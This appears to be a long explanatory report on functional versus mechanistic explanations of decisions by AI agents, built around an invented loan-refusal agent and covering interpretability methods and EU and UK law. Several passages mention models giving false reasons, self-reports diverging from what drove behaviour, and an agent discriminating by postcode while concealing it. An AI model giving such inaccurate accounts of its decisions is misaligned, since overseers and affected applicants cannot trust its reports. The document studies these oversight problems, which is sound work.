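# Functional explainability of decisions made by AI agents: what it requires and where it falls short

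## What it means to explain an agent's decision

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by calling outside tools and reacting to the results. When an agent refuses a loan or closes an account, it makes an automated decision, which is a decision that affects somebody and that software makes wholly or largely on its own. A *functional explanation* of the decision states the agent's goal, the information and rules it worked with, the actions it took and what would have changed the outcome, but not the computation inside the model. A *mechanistic explanation* describes that computation by identifying the model's internal components, and the operations on them, that caused the decision. Functional explainability is the extent to which somebody can produce a correct functional explanation when asked. It is a property of the agent together with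 the software, people and records around it.

### How an agent works

The language model is one component of an agent. By itself, it takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it cannot look up a credit score or send a letter. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses a language model as its reasoning engine "rather than being an LLM itself". The system adds perception, memory, tools and a loop of action and feedback.

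A program around the model, often called the harness, runs this loop. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in these terms. In each round, the harness builds a prompt from the standing instructions, the list of available tools, the user's request and whatever has happened so far. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to outside software, such as a database query or a payment. The harness executes any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

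The prompt therefore grows with every round. Anthropic lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history among its contents. A model's context window limits the number of tokens it can take in and put out in one call, and OpenAI points out in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that an agent could use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The harness then has to shorten or drop something. Explaining a decision made late in a long run requires knowing which earlier results were still in the prompt, because a document the agent retrieved an hour before may no longer have been there.

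Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, treat one run of an agent as a sequence, which they call its trajectory:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, o_0, \ldots, s_T)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes and $o_t$ is the observation that comes back. These repeat at every step until the run ends in state $s_T$. For an agent built on a language model, the state is mostly the accumulated prompt, plus anything the harness keeps in a separate memory. The execution trace is the record of the trajectory and consists of the instructions, tool calls, results, messages and approvals of one run.

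An invented example will serve from here on. A bank has an agent that decides loan applications under the bank's lending policy. The agent may send a refusal only after an employee has approved it. One application takes six actions:

| Step $t$ | Action $a_t$ | Observation $o_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the application | The applicant's details and stated income |
| 1 | Fetch the credit score | 588 |
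| 2 | Retrieve the lending policy | Minimum score: 600 |
| 3 | Query the income records | Error: the query fails |
| 4 | Ask an employee to approve a refusal | Approval, after 40 seconds |
| 5 | Send the refusal | Confirmation that the message went out |

Each observation becomes part of the next state. After step 2, the state $s_3$ contains both the score and the minimum, so the agent already had grounds for refusal before it sent the income query that failed.

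### Why explanations of single predictions fall short

Most methods in explainable AI, a field that developed around opaque machine-learning models, explain something simpler than an agent's decision. Chaduvula and colleagues call this the static setting, in which a fixed mapping $y = f(x)$ turns one input into one output and the explanation covers only that output. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes "data-driven" work, which explains machine-learning models and makes up most of the field, from a much smaller body of "goal-driven" work on autonomous agents. BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents follow an older design in which programmers write goals and beliefs into the system as explicit data that can be looked up to explain a decision, whereas a language model contains no explicit list of goals and beliefs.

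Suppose the bank used a statistical scorecard instead of an agent. The scorecard takes figures about the applicant and returns a probability of default, say 0.62, against an average of 0.40 across all applicants. SHAP, a common method of feature attribution, divides the 0.22 difference among the inputs: perhaps +0.15 for the credit score, +0.09 for existing debt and −0.02 for a long time in the same job. It calculates each share by adding that input to every possible combination of the others and averaging the change in the output. LIME, another attribution method, fits a simple model to the scorecard's outputs for cases close to this applicant and takes the inputs' scores from that model. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have reversed the result. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes an applicant with a debt level of 65% who would have received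 the loan if that level had been 35%.

All of these need a fixed list of inputs, which is hard to specify for an agent. Putting the loan run into the static form, with the application as $x$ and the refusal as $y$, leaves the credit score out of the inputs because the agent fetched it during the run. Alternatively, one could explain a single step, with the whole state $s_t$ as the input and the next action as the output. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that attribution can be informative at that level if one also knows which other actions were open to the agent and which parts of the state were relevant to the choice, and can combine the explanations of separate steps into an account of the run.

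People also ask different questions about a run, such as why the agent chose a certain tool, gave up a strategy or failed to recover from an error. In the loan case, someone at the bank might ask why the agent didn't retry the failed income query before going to an employee, and a ranking of the applicant's details cannot explain that.

### Functional and mechanistic answers to "why"

The distinction between mechanistic and functional explanations is older than AI agents. *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, a chapter by Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, illustrates it with a beeping alarm clock. A mechanistic explanation of the beeping cites parts and immediate causes, in this case a closed circuit between a power source and a buzzer. A functional explanation cites a function or goal, in this case waking the clock's owner.

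Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld treat both explanations as causal, though the causal claim is less explicit in the functional one. Saying that a professor set a surprise quiz "to assess her students" means that she already wanted to assess them and believed a quiz would do it, and that this led her to set one. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld cite an experiment, published by Lombrozo and Susan Carey in 2006, in which adults judged explanations of short stories. Roughly, participants accepted a functional explanation of a property only if they also agreed that the thing would probably have lacked the property if the property had not served that function.

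Saying that the agent refused the loan in order to comply with the lending policy implies that it would probably not have refused on this ground if the policy had set a lower minimum. If that causal claim is false, so is the explanation, however well the refusal fits the rules. A functional explanation can therefore be wrong in a way that reading the policy will not reveal.

A functional explanation also holds when an agent reaches the same end by a different route. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld use William James's example of iron filings, which stay pressed against a wall that separates them from a magnet, while Romeo climbs over the wall to reach Juliet. Romeo's goal stays the same, but his path depends on circumstances. If the bank's agent had retrieved the policy before the credit score, the functional explanation of the refusal would have been the same. That explanation would also hold if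 the bank switched to another company's model, provided the new model responded to the score and the policy in the same way. The bank would need a new mechanistic explanation, however, unless the new network turned out to contain the same internal structures.

For neural networks, *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) divides the mechanistic approach into decomposition, localization and recomposition. Researchers divide the system into components, identify what each one does, and show how the organised components produce the behaviour. In language models, they look for features and circuits, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026). Features are directions in the space of the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that encode a concept a person would recognise. Circuits are parts of the network that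 carry out a recognisable procedure, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. According to the same paper, most of the successful explanations so far come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, unlike an agent's run, in which every action changes the next input.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) points out that the same system can be described at several levels, and argues that questions about why it performed an action are often best answered at a high level, much as people usually explain someone's conduct by aims and beliefs rather than neurons. What counts as "mechanistic" depends on the level. At the level of the bank, the model is one component alongside the score database, the income records and the employee, so an account of how these pass information to one another also describes a mechanism. Here, an account is mechanistic if it describes the model's inner workings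 and functional if it treats the model as a single part. Researchers dispute whether a functional explanation is good enough.

### A term without a settled definition

Neither "functional explainability" nor "explainability" on its own has an agreed meaning. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) argues that the field has no common definition, metrics or benchmarks for success. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of research on self-adaptive software, found a definition, explicit or implicit, in only 56 of 105 studies. In *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), the law firm Debevoise proposes separate names for model, process and data explainability.

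Part of the disagreement is about what should be explained. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, treats explainability as the extent to which a *model's* output can be explained to a human. According to Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, the international standard ISO 22989 treats it as a property of an AI *system*, which must express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. The difference hardly matters for a scorecard, but for the loan agent it determines whether the explanation should include the failed query and the employee's approval. Functional explainability here means explainability of the whole system, so the explanation should include both.

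*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines a system $S_E$ as explainable if it can produce, by some means, an explanation of a fact $X$ about a system $S_X$, for a target group $G$ and with a goal $\theta$. The two systems can be different. In the loan case, $S_X$ is the agent, $X$ is the refusal, and $S_E$ could be a separate program that works from the execution trace. $G$ might be the applicants, and $\theta$ might be to let them contest the decision.

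Explanation is distinct from transparency, traceability and auditability. Transparency means that people can get appropriate information about a system, whether or not that information explains a particular decision. Traceability means that people can follow a result back through the steps and data that led to it. Auditability means that the system produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to reconstruct and judge what it did. Usage of these terms also varies. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) use transparency as an umbrella term that covers explainability and auditability, and reserve "interpretability" for insight into internal mechanisms.

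### Three audiences

Raza and colleagues sort the people who need explanations into end users, developers, auditors, regulators and affected third parties. For decisions about individuals, the main audiences are the person affected, the operator (the organisation that runs the agent and is accountable for it) and the regulator.

The person affected by a decision wants to know why they got this result and what they could do about it. This person is often not the agent's user. The loan applicant, for example, may never interact with the agent and sees only the refusal. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes several types of explanation, including rationale, responsibility and data explanations. For the applicant, these would cover the reason for the refusal, who is accountable for it, and the score and other information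 used to reach it.

The operator wants to know whether the agent did what it was told to do and, if not, at which step it went wrong. The bank will care about the failed query even if it made no difference to this applicant, because the next applicant may have a score of 640 and need the income check. An applicant can judge whether a letter explaining the decision is clear but has almost no way to tell whether it is true. The operator, or the developer it bought the agent from, is better placed to test an explanation for faithfulness, the degree to which it states what actually caused the decision. *What is an intelligent system?* assigns that test to the developer, who knows the system's internal processes.

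The regulator asks whether the operator can show that this decision, and others like it, followed the rules, and can show who was responsible. A clear letter to the applicant is not enough, because the regulator needs evidence it can check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance for multi-step agents will depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting the chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers or acts.

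### The refusal, explained in different ways

A feature attribution for the moment when the agent proposed a refusal would score each piece of text in the prompt. "588" and "600" would probably rank near the top. The attribution would not show whether the credit score belonged to the right person, or what happened between the proposal and the letter.

A mechanistic explanation would describe the same moment in more detail. It might identify a feature that is active when a number falls below a threshold, and a circuit that links this comparison to the choice of "refuse". Researchers could test the explanation by suppressing the feature and checking whether the model still proposed a refusal. They might also find that something else in the application, such as the applicant's address, had pushed the model towards refusal. Nobody can yet do this for a whole run. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes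 full mechanistic understanding of long agentic behaviour as "far beyond current capabilities", though it considers work on particular safety-critical mechanisms feasible in the near term. Even a complete account of the model would leave out why the bank set the minimum at 600 and what the employee did in those 40 seconds.

The agent might report, in its chain of thought or in reply to a later question, "The score is below the minimum, so I must refuse." This has the form of a functional explanation and may be correct, but Chaduvula and colleagues warn that such model-generated text can differ from what drove the behaviour. They recommend comparing each stated intention with the logged action and its result.

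A functional explanation drawn from the trace, the policy and the agent's permissions could run as follows:

> The agent's task was to decide the loan application under the lending policy. It had the applicant's credit score of 588, which was below the policy's minimum of 600. It had no income records because the query for them failed. It needed an employee's approval to refuse, which it received after 40 seconds. The agent then sent the refusal. If the score had been 600 or more, the policy's minimum would not have ruled out the loan.

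The applicant mainly needs the second and last sentences. The operator will want the error message behind the failed query. The regulator will want to know what the employee had on screen, because the trace shows how long the approval took but cannot show whether anyone read the file.

The last sentence of the explanation deliberately covers only the policy, so anyone can check it by reading the policy. It does not cover what the *agent* would have done with a score of 600. In the scorecard version, one can change the score and compute $f(x)$ again. In the agent's run, a different score at step 1 could have changed every later action. The income records would still have been missing, and the agent might have repeated the query, passed the case to an employee or refused anyway. To find out, somebody would have to run the agent again from step 1 with the new score, probably more than once,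 because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt.

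## Is a functional explanation enough? The conceptual arguments

The main objection to functional explanations is that they leave out the model, which proposed the refusal. How serious this omission is depends partly on whether anyone could supply what is missing. Researchers can now trace parts of the computation behind a single short output, but they cannot do this for an agent's whole run.

### How researchers look inside a model

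One neuron in a language model may respond to several unrelated concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, therefore calls neurons poor units of interpretation and teaches sparse autoencoders as an alternative. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In its basic form, it turns a vector of activations $x$ into feature strengths $f$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

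$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Since $f$ has many more entries than $x$, concepts that share neurons can each get their own entry. Somebody still has to decide what each feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

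A transcoder is a similar network that predicts the output of one block of the model from the block's input. Researchers can replace the original blocks with transcoders, follow how features in one layer affect features in the next, and draw the result as an attribution graph. According to *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the graph's nodes are the pieces of the prompt, the active features and the candidate output, and its edges give the direct effect of one node on another. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed two steps inside the model, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers test such a finding with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

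The graph describes a substitute for the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the substitute matches the original exactly on the prompt under study because "error nodes" supply whatever the transcoders miss. The method also holds fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier pieces of text the model draws on at each point. A graph of the loan refusal might show that "588" and "600" both contributed, but it would not explain why the model drew on one when processing the other. In a related method built on sparse autoencoders, removing some of the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the part researchers could interpret depended on error nodes they could not interpret.

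How much of an output does a graph explain? One measure is the replacement score:

$$R = \frac{\text{influence along paths without error nodes}}{\text{influence along all paths from the prompt to the output}}$$

If 70% of the prompt's influence on the word "refuse" passed through features alone, $R$ would be 0.7. The completeness score makes a similar calculation for each node, using only the direct influence on that node, then averages over the nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* averaged both scores over 100 prompts and called this a substantial evaluation, given how much computation each graph takes.

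Both scores describe single outputs on chosen prompts, so researchers cannot use them to work out what share of a model's behaviour they can explain. A high score also does not mean that anyone understands the features. Labelling the features takes so much human work that *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) and *ADAG* (2026) both propose ways to automate it. *ADAG* treats it as a separate question whether a circuit found for one output tells us anything about others.

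A full mechanistic explanation would meet a higher standard than a functional one. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* uses a 2021 OpenAI project as a model case. The researchers studied a curve-detecting circuit in an image classifier and aimed to understand it well enough to rebuild it from scratch in a new network.

### From one output to a whole run

Mechanistic work on agents has begun with single steps. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) examines the moment when a model starts a tool call. The model combines information from the wording of the request, the task content and the tool descriptions. The researchers tested the combined effect on the decision by changing the model's internal state at that moment. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds an attribution graph for one step of a chain of thought and looks for structural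 signs of an error in that step.

An attribution graph explains one token, so if the loan agent wrote 500 tokens over its six actions, a complete account would take 500 graphs and some way of joining them. Gaps in the explanation would also accumulate. If features carried 80% of the influence at every step and these shares multiplied along the run, features alone would account for about 26% of the influence after six steps and almost none after a hundred.

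When an agent uses tools, part of the causal chain lies outside the model. The network's activations cannot show why the income query failed or whether 588 was the right applicant's score. Memory adds another difficulty. An agent may save a note early in a run and read it hundreds of steps later, so explaining the later step requires explaining why the agent wrote the note. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* adds that failures compound over long runs and that the computation responsible may be spread across many components and many points in the run.

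These methods also require access to the model's weights and activations. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* replaced modules inside the model. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could do the same in principle. A bank that pays for a hosted model normally sends text and gets text back, so it would need the developer's help. There appears to be no published case of a bank using circuits or attribution graphs to explain a decision about a customer.

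### The comparison with human decision-makers

Courts and employers hold people to account without using neuroscience. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, argue that AI systems can meet the same standard. They reviewed when US law requires explanations from people and found that the situations vary widely, but the required content is similar. An explanation generally has to show whether and how certain factors affected the outcome, including what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases ended differently.

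None of these questions is about the inside of the decision-maker. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat the explanation as a separate system that makes its own predictions. For an input $x$, the AI system outputs $\hat{y}$ and the explanation predicts $\tilde{y}$. The explanation is faithful near $x$ if $\tilde{y} = \hat{y}$ for $x$ and for small changes to it. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, for example, one can change only the applicant's race and see whether the outcome changes. This test is easier with software than with people, because a loan officer who is given the same case twice will remember the first time. But a loan officer can often give her reasons afterwards without having planned to, whereas the designers of an AI system must arrange in advance for it to store the information an explanation will need.

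In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics of opaque algorithms often apply a double standard, since much human decision-making is opaque too. They suspect that people demand so much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Young (2022) reports a similar view from the New York University researcher Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. If people do make this mistake, it would help explain the double standard, but it would not settle whether a stricter standard for AI is justified.

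Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, defends holding AI to a stricter standard of transparency than people. He does not dispute that AI may be as transparent as people, but he argues that people's hidden processes evolved slowly and are much the same from one person to the next, so we have a fair idea of what they will lead to. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and have different goals. A prejudiced loan officer will probably discriminate in familiar ways, while an AI system might find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill also relies on far more contentious scenarios in which an AI system destroys humanity while carrying out its instructions, but his argument about discrimination does not need them.

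Hill's objection is serious for a bank. The bank could switch its agent to a new model overnight, and years of experience with the old model might be a poor guide to the new one's mistakes. The bank therefore needs more evidence about its agent than about a long-serving loan officer, but this does not mean the evidence has to be mechanistic. A large set of test applications, rerun after every change of model, may reveal more about how the agent treats applicants than a partial graph of one decision.

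### Everyday explanations and scientific models

Another argument for functional explanations is that they have the form people expect. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) draws on philosophy and the social sciences to argue that answers to why-questions should be contrastive, selective and open to conversation. For example, a loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan rather than granting it. She wants to hear the one or two factors that made the difference, and she may have a follow-up question.

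Most methods in explainable AI produce simplified models of a complex system. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these models to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but inaccurate at very large and very small scales. Experts who know where a simplified model holds can use it to answer what-if questions. Someone who thinks it describes how the system actually works may be misled, because it may be accurate only for cases close to the one being explained.

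This is a good reason to send the applicant a short functional explanation rather than a chart of SHAP values, but a weaker reason to stop looking inside the model, since a mechanistic finding can also support a contrastive answer. If researchers suppressed one feature and the agent then granted the loan, they would have found something that made the difference between refusal and approval.

Selectiveness also has a drawback, since the bank can choose whether the letter says "the score was below 600" or "the agent had no income records" when both are true. The warning about simplified models applies to functional explanations too. "The agent refuses applicants with scores below 600" is a simple model of the agent's behaviour, and it may hold only for some applicants. For example, the agent might refuse someone with a score of 590 when the income records are missing, but ask an employee for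 an exception when the records show a high salary. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a single weight for each factor cannot capture this kind of dependence between factors, and a sentence that names only the score cannot capture it either.

### What reasons are for

The comparison with people assumes that an explanation serves the same purposes whether a person or a machine made the decision. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) deny this in *The Case Against Explainability*. They find that the law has people give reasons in order to improve decisions, support due process, respect the autonomy of the people involved and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. In their view, the explanations AI systems give end users achieve only the last of these.

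Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that the duty to give reasons improves decisions by putting pressure on the person who makes them. An official who must justify a refusal slows down, worries about what colleagues or a reviewing court will think, and leans towards decisions she can defend. An algorithm has no reputation to lose, and an explanation that another program generates afterwards does not change its output. On due process, they regard the output of methods such as SHAP as a clue for experts, which a layperson can rarely use. The operator's interests may also conflict with the applicant's, which would give the operator a motive to keep the explanation vague. They also doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy.

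Explanations do make decisions easier to accept, and this worries Wasserman Rozen and colleagues most. Language models can write convincing explanations for wrong decisions and tailor them to the reader. An applicant persuaded by such an explanation may give up a challenge she would have won.

Part of this criticism applies to agents, but a duty to give reasons can still influence the people around them. The employee who approved the refusal in 40 seconds might take longer if she had to write down why. The managers who set the minimum score might reconsider it if they had to defend it to every applicant it ruled out. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations may influence designers and operators, though they expect the effect to be small. They also list preserving records for later review as a benefit of giving reasons. An execution trace does this, and an applicant's lawyer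 could use it to find out whose credit score the agent fetched.

That benefit exists only if someone outside the bank can see the trace. An applicant who has only the letter is in the position that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear. They concede that they have no alternative to offer.

### What a trace makes transparent

Part of the disagreement is about what someone needs to know. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program follows, *structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and *run transparency* is knowing how the program actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data it used. Creel's "functional" refers only to the algorithm, so it is narrower than the "functional" in "functional explanation".

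Creel argues that a system can have any one of these forms of transparency without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon and corrupt its data, and scientists who knew the algorithm and the code perfectly could still miss this unless they examined the particular run. Conversely, a person can follow every calculation in a small neural network from input to output and still not know what rule the network has learned.

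An execution trace provides only partial run transparency. The trace of the loan decision contains the score, the text of the policy, the error message and the time of the approval, but traces don't normally include the model's activations or the state of the hardware. The harness's source code would provide structural transparency for the software around the model, but the weights would not provide it for the model itself, because nobody can yet work out a decision procedure from them.

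Functional transparency in Creel's sense is harder to get. The lending policy states the rule that the bank wanted the agent to follow, but we cannot tell from one run whether the agent did follow it. Creel similarly objects to definitions that call a model transparent once a person can step through its path from one input to one output, because the person may have picked an easy path, such as one that leads straight to an error message.

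Creel accepts that one form of transparency can be enough for a particular purpose. Run transparency is enough to check whether the agent had the right person's score. But to check whether the agent treats applicants from different areas alike, the bank has to know what rule it follows.

### Two rules, one trace

Suppose the applicant who scored 588 lives in an area where many earlier borrowers defaulted. The agent might have refused her because it refuses everyone with a score below 600, or because it refuses applicants from certain postcodes. Either rule could produce the same trace, because the agent had both the score and the address in its prompt before it asked for approval. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

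The agent might also combine the two considerations and refuse applicants who fail either test, or only those who fail both. Assuming that nothing else about the applicants matters, the four possible rules have these results:

| Score | Postcode on the list? | Score rule | Postcode rule | Fails either test | Fails both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 588 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
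| 588 | No | Refuse | Lend | Refuse | Lend |
| 640 | Yes | Lend | Refuse | Refuse | Lend |
| 640 | No | Lend | Lend | Lend | Lend |

The real applicant is in the top row, where all the rules agree. The two middle rows together are enough to tell the rules apart, because each rule gives a different pair of answers there.

The bank might reply that the refusal was correct, since the policy rules out a score of 588. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which identifies what led to a decision, from a justification, which shows why the decision was right. The score justifies this refusal under the policy, whatever led the agent to refuse. But if the agent uses the postcode rule, it will also refuse a neighbour with a score of 640, and the applicant will waste her time if she raises her score and reapplies.

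A trace can exclude some rules. If the agent had asked for approval before fetching the score, the score could not have been its reason for proposing a refusal. Here the order of events fits both rules, so the bank needs other evidence. The agent's statement that the score was too low is not enough, because a model could write that sentence under either rule, and experiments have found models giving false reasons.

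The most direct test is to rerun the case several times with a different address or a different score. Past decisions can also help. If the agent refused 30 of 100 applicants with scores between 600 and 650 from the listed postcodes, but only 10 of 100 similar applicants from elsewhere, a minimum score of 600 could not account for the difference. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some discrimination shows up only in such totals, but that totals cannot establish what happened in one person's case. The comparison also fails if almost everyone from the listed postcodes scores below 600, because the bank then has hardly any cases like those in the third row of the table.

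Deleting the address from the application would not guarantee that sensitive information plays no part in the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that AI systems can easily reconstruct such information from other data, such as shopping patterns. To check for these proxies, a bank must keep the sensitive information for testing, under rules that bar its use in the decisions themselves.

Mechanistic evidence could help explain the individual decision. Researchers with access to the weights could look for features that represent the address, suppress them and see whether the agent still proposed a refusal. If the agent no longer proposed one, the address mattered in this case. If it still did, the result would support the score rule, but the address might have had an effect through features the researchers had not found or through the error nodes.

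The bank could also avoid part of the problem by having ordinary code check the score against the minimum and issue the refusal before the model saw the application. Anyone could then read the rule in the code and confirm from the trace that it had been applied. This works only for rules that programmers can write down exactly. The model would still have to judge whether the bank should lend to an applicant with a score of 640 and an irregular income, and its reasons for that judgment would be as uncertain as before.

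## What law and supervisors ask for: the legal texts

The trace of the loan refusal fits both an explanation based on the applicant's score and one based on her postcode. European data protection law and US credit law both require the bank to give the actual reasons for the refusal, so a letter citing the score would break either law if the agent had relied on the postcode. Neither law requires the bank to describe the computation inside the model.

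### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, which here is the bank. Article 13 requires the bank to tell applicants about automated decision-making when it collects data from them. Article 14 sets a similar duty for data from other sources, such as a credit agency, and gives the bank a month at most. Article 15 lets people ask for the information, even after a decision, and the bank normally has one month to answer. Under all three articles, the bank must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them.

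These duties apply at least to decisions covered by Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on contract or consent, the applicant can give her view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

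Lawyers argued for years over whether Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation, because only the preamble, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she was not creditworthy. An Austrian court found clear signs that the information she had received was incorrect.

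That court appointed an expert to determine what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give her. This included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

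The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data were used in the decision, and the company cannot refuse to give one because its system is complex. For a credit profile like hers, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result.

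For the loan agent, this rules out answering the applicant with an attribution graph, for the same reason that it rules out a formula, and it also rules out a printout of the whole trace. A short functional explanation with a counterfactual has the right form, but it must describe the procedure "actually applied". From the trace and the lending policy alone, the bank knows only which procedure the agent was supposed to apply. It needs the reruns with a changed address or score to learn which one the agent did apply, and before it tells the applicant that a higher score would have got her the loan.

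It is also unclear which data an agent "used" when its prompt contained the whole application but some details may not have affected the decision. The judgment concerns a credit score and does not address this. A careful bank would tell the applicant what information the agent had and, separately, which parts affected the decision in tests.

The Austrian court feared that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give false information. The Court of Justice's ruling lets the applicant check the explanation only in part. She could demand the credit profile that the phone company had actually received, and an explanation of why it differed from the result she had been sent. She could also check her own data for errors. But the ruling does not give her other people's scores or the means to run the calculation herself.

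A data protection authority or a court may be able to see more than the applicant. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access where it would reveal one. The Court of Justice rejected such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. For example, the bank might not want applicants to read the agent's standing instructions, because they could learn from them how to word an application. It would have to make that case to the authority, which could meanwhile compare the instructions and test results with the letter.

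### Whether a 40-second approval counts

An employee approved the refusal, so the bank could argue that the decision was not "solely" automated and that Article 22 does not apply. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this argument in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, which the Court of Justice draws on in its *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely passes on the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

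The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a test of this kind to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and said its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had.

No rule sets a minimum review time, but the bank is in difficulty whether or not the employee had discretion. If the policy allows no exceptions, she may have had nothing to check except that 588 is less than 600, which she could see almost at once. But then she probably lacked the authority the guidelines require to decide otherwise. If she did have discretion, she should have looked at the rest of the file and noticed that the income records were missing, and 40 seconds is very little time for that.

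The bank could still produce evidence that its employees influenced decisions. The approval screen might have shown the full application and the failed query. Employees might often send cases back, and the bank might be able to name refusals that they had turned into loans. If they had approved each of the last 5,000 proposals within a minute, it would be hard to believe that they had any influence. The GDPR's principle of accountability requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a bank whose only evidence is a timestamp should treat the refusal as solely automated. The legal test therefore makes the bank's records of its employees' work as important as its records of the agent's.

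In *SCHUFA*, a ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German credit agency in the case had argued that it only supplied the scores and that the lenders made the decisions. On that view, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either of them, because the lender did not know how the agency had arrived at the score and the agency would not have owed her an explanation. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that *SCHUFA* left open how much the applicant can find out, a question the Court took up in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

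A policy that rules out everyone below 600 draws very strongly on the score. The applicant could therefore ask the credit agency to explain the score of 588, whatever the bank employee did in her 40 seconds. The applicant would also need an explanation from the bank, because the agency doesn't know about the failed income query. One refusal can lead to explanations from two companies, since neither has the records to write both.

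British law has moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with new provisions, in force since February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that definition must consider how far profiling produced the decision. They allow most significant automated decisions that do not use sensitive data, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British bank therefore has less reason than a German one to insist that an employee made the decision, because it can accept that the agent did and provide these safeguards.

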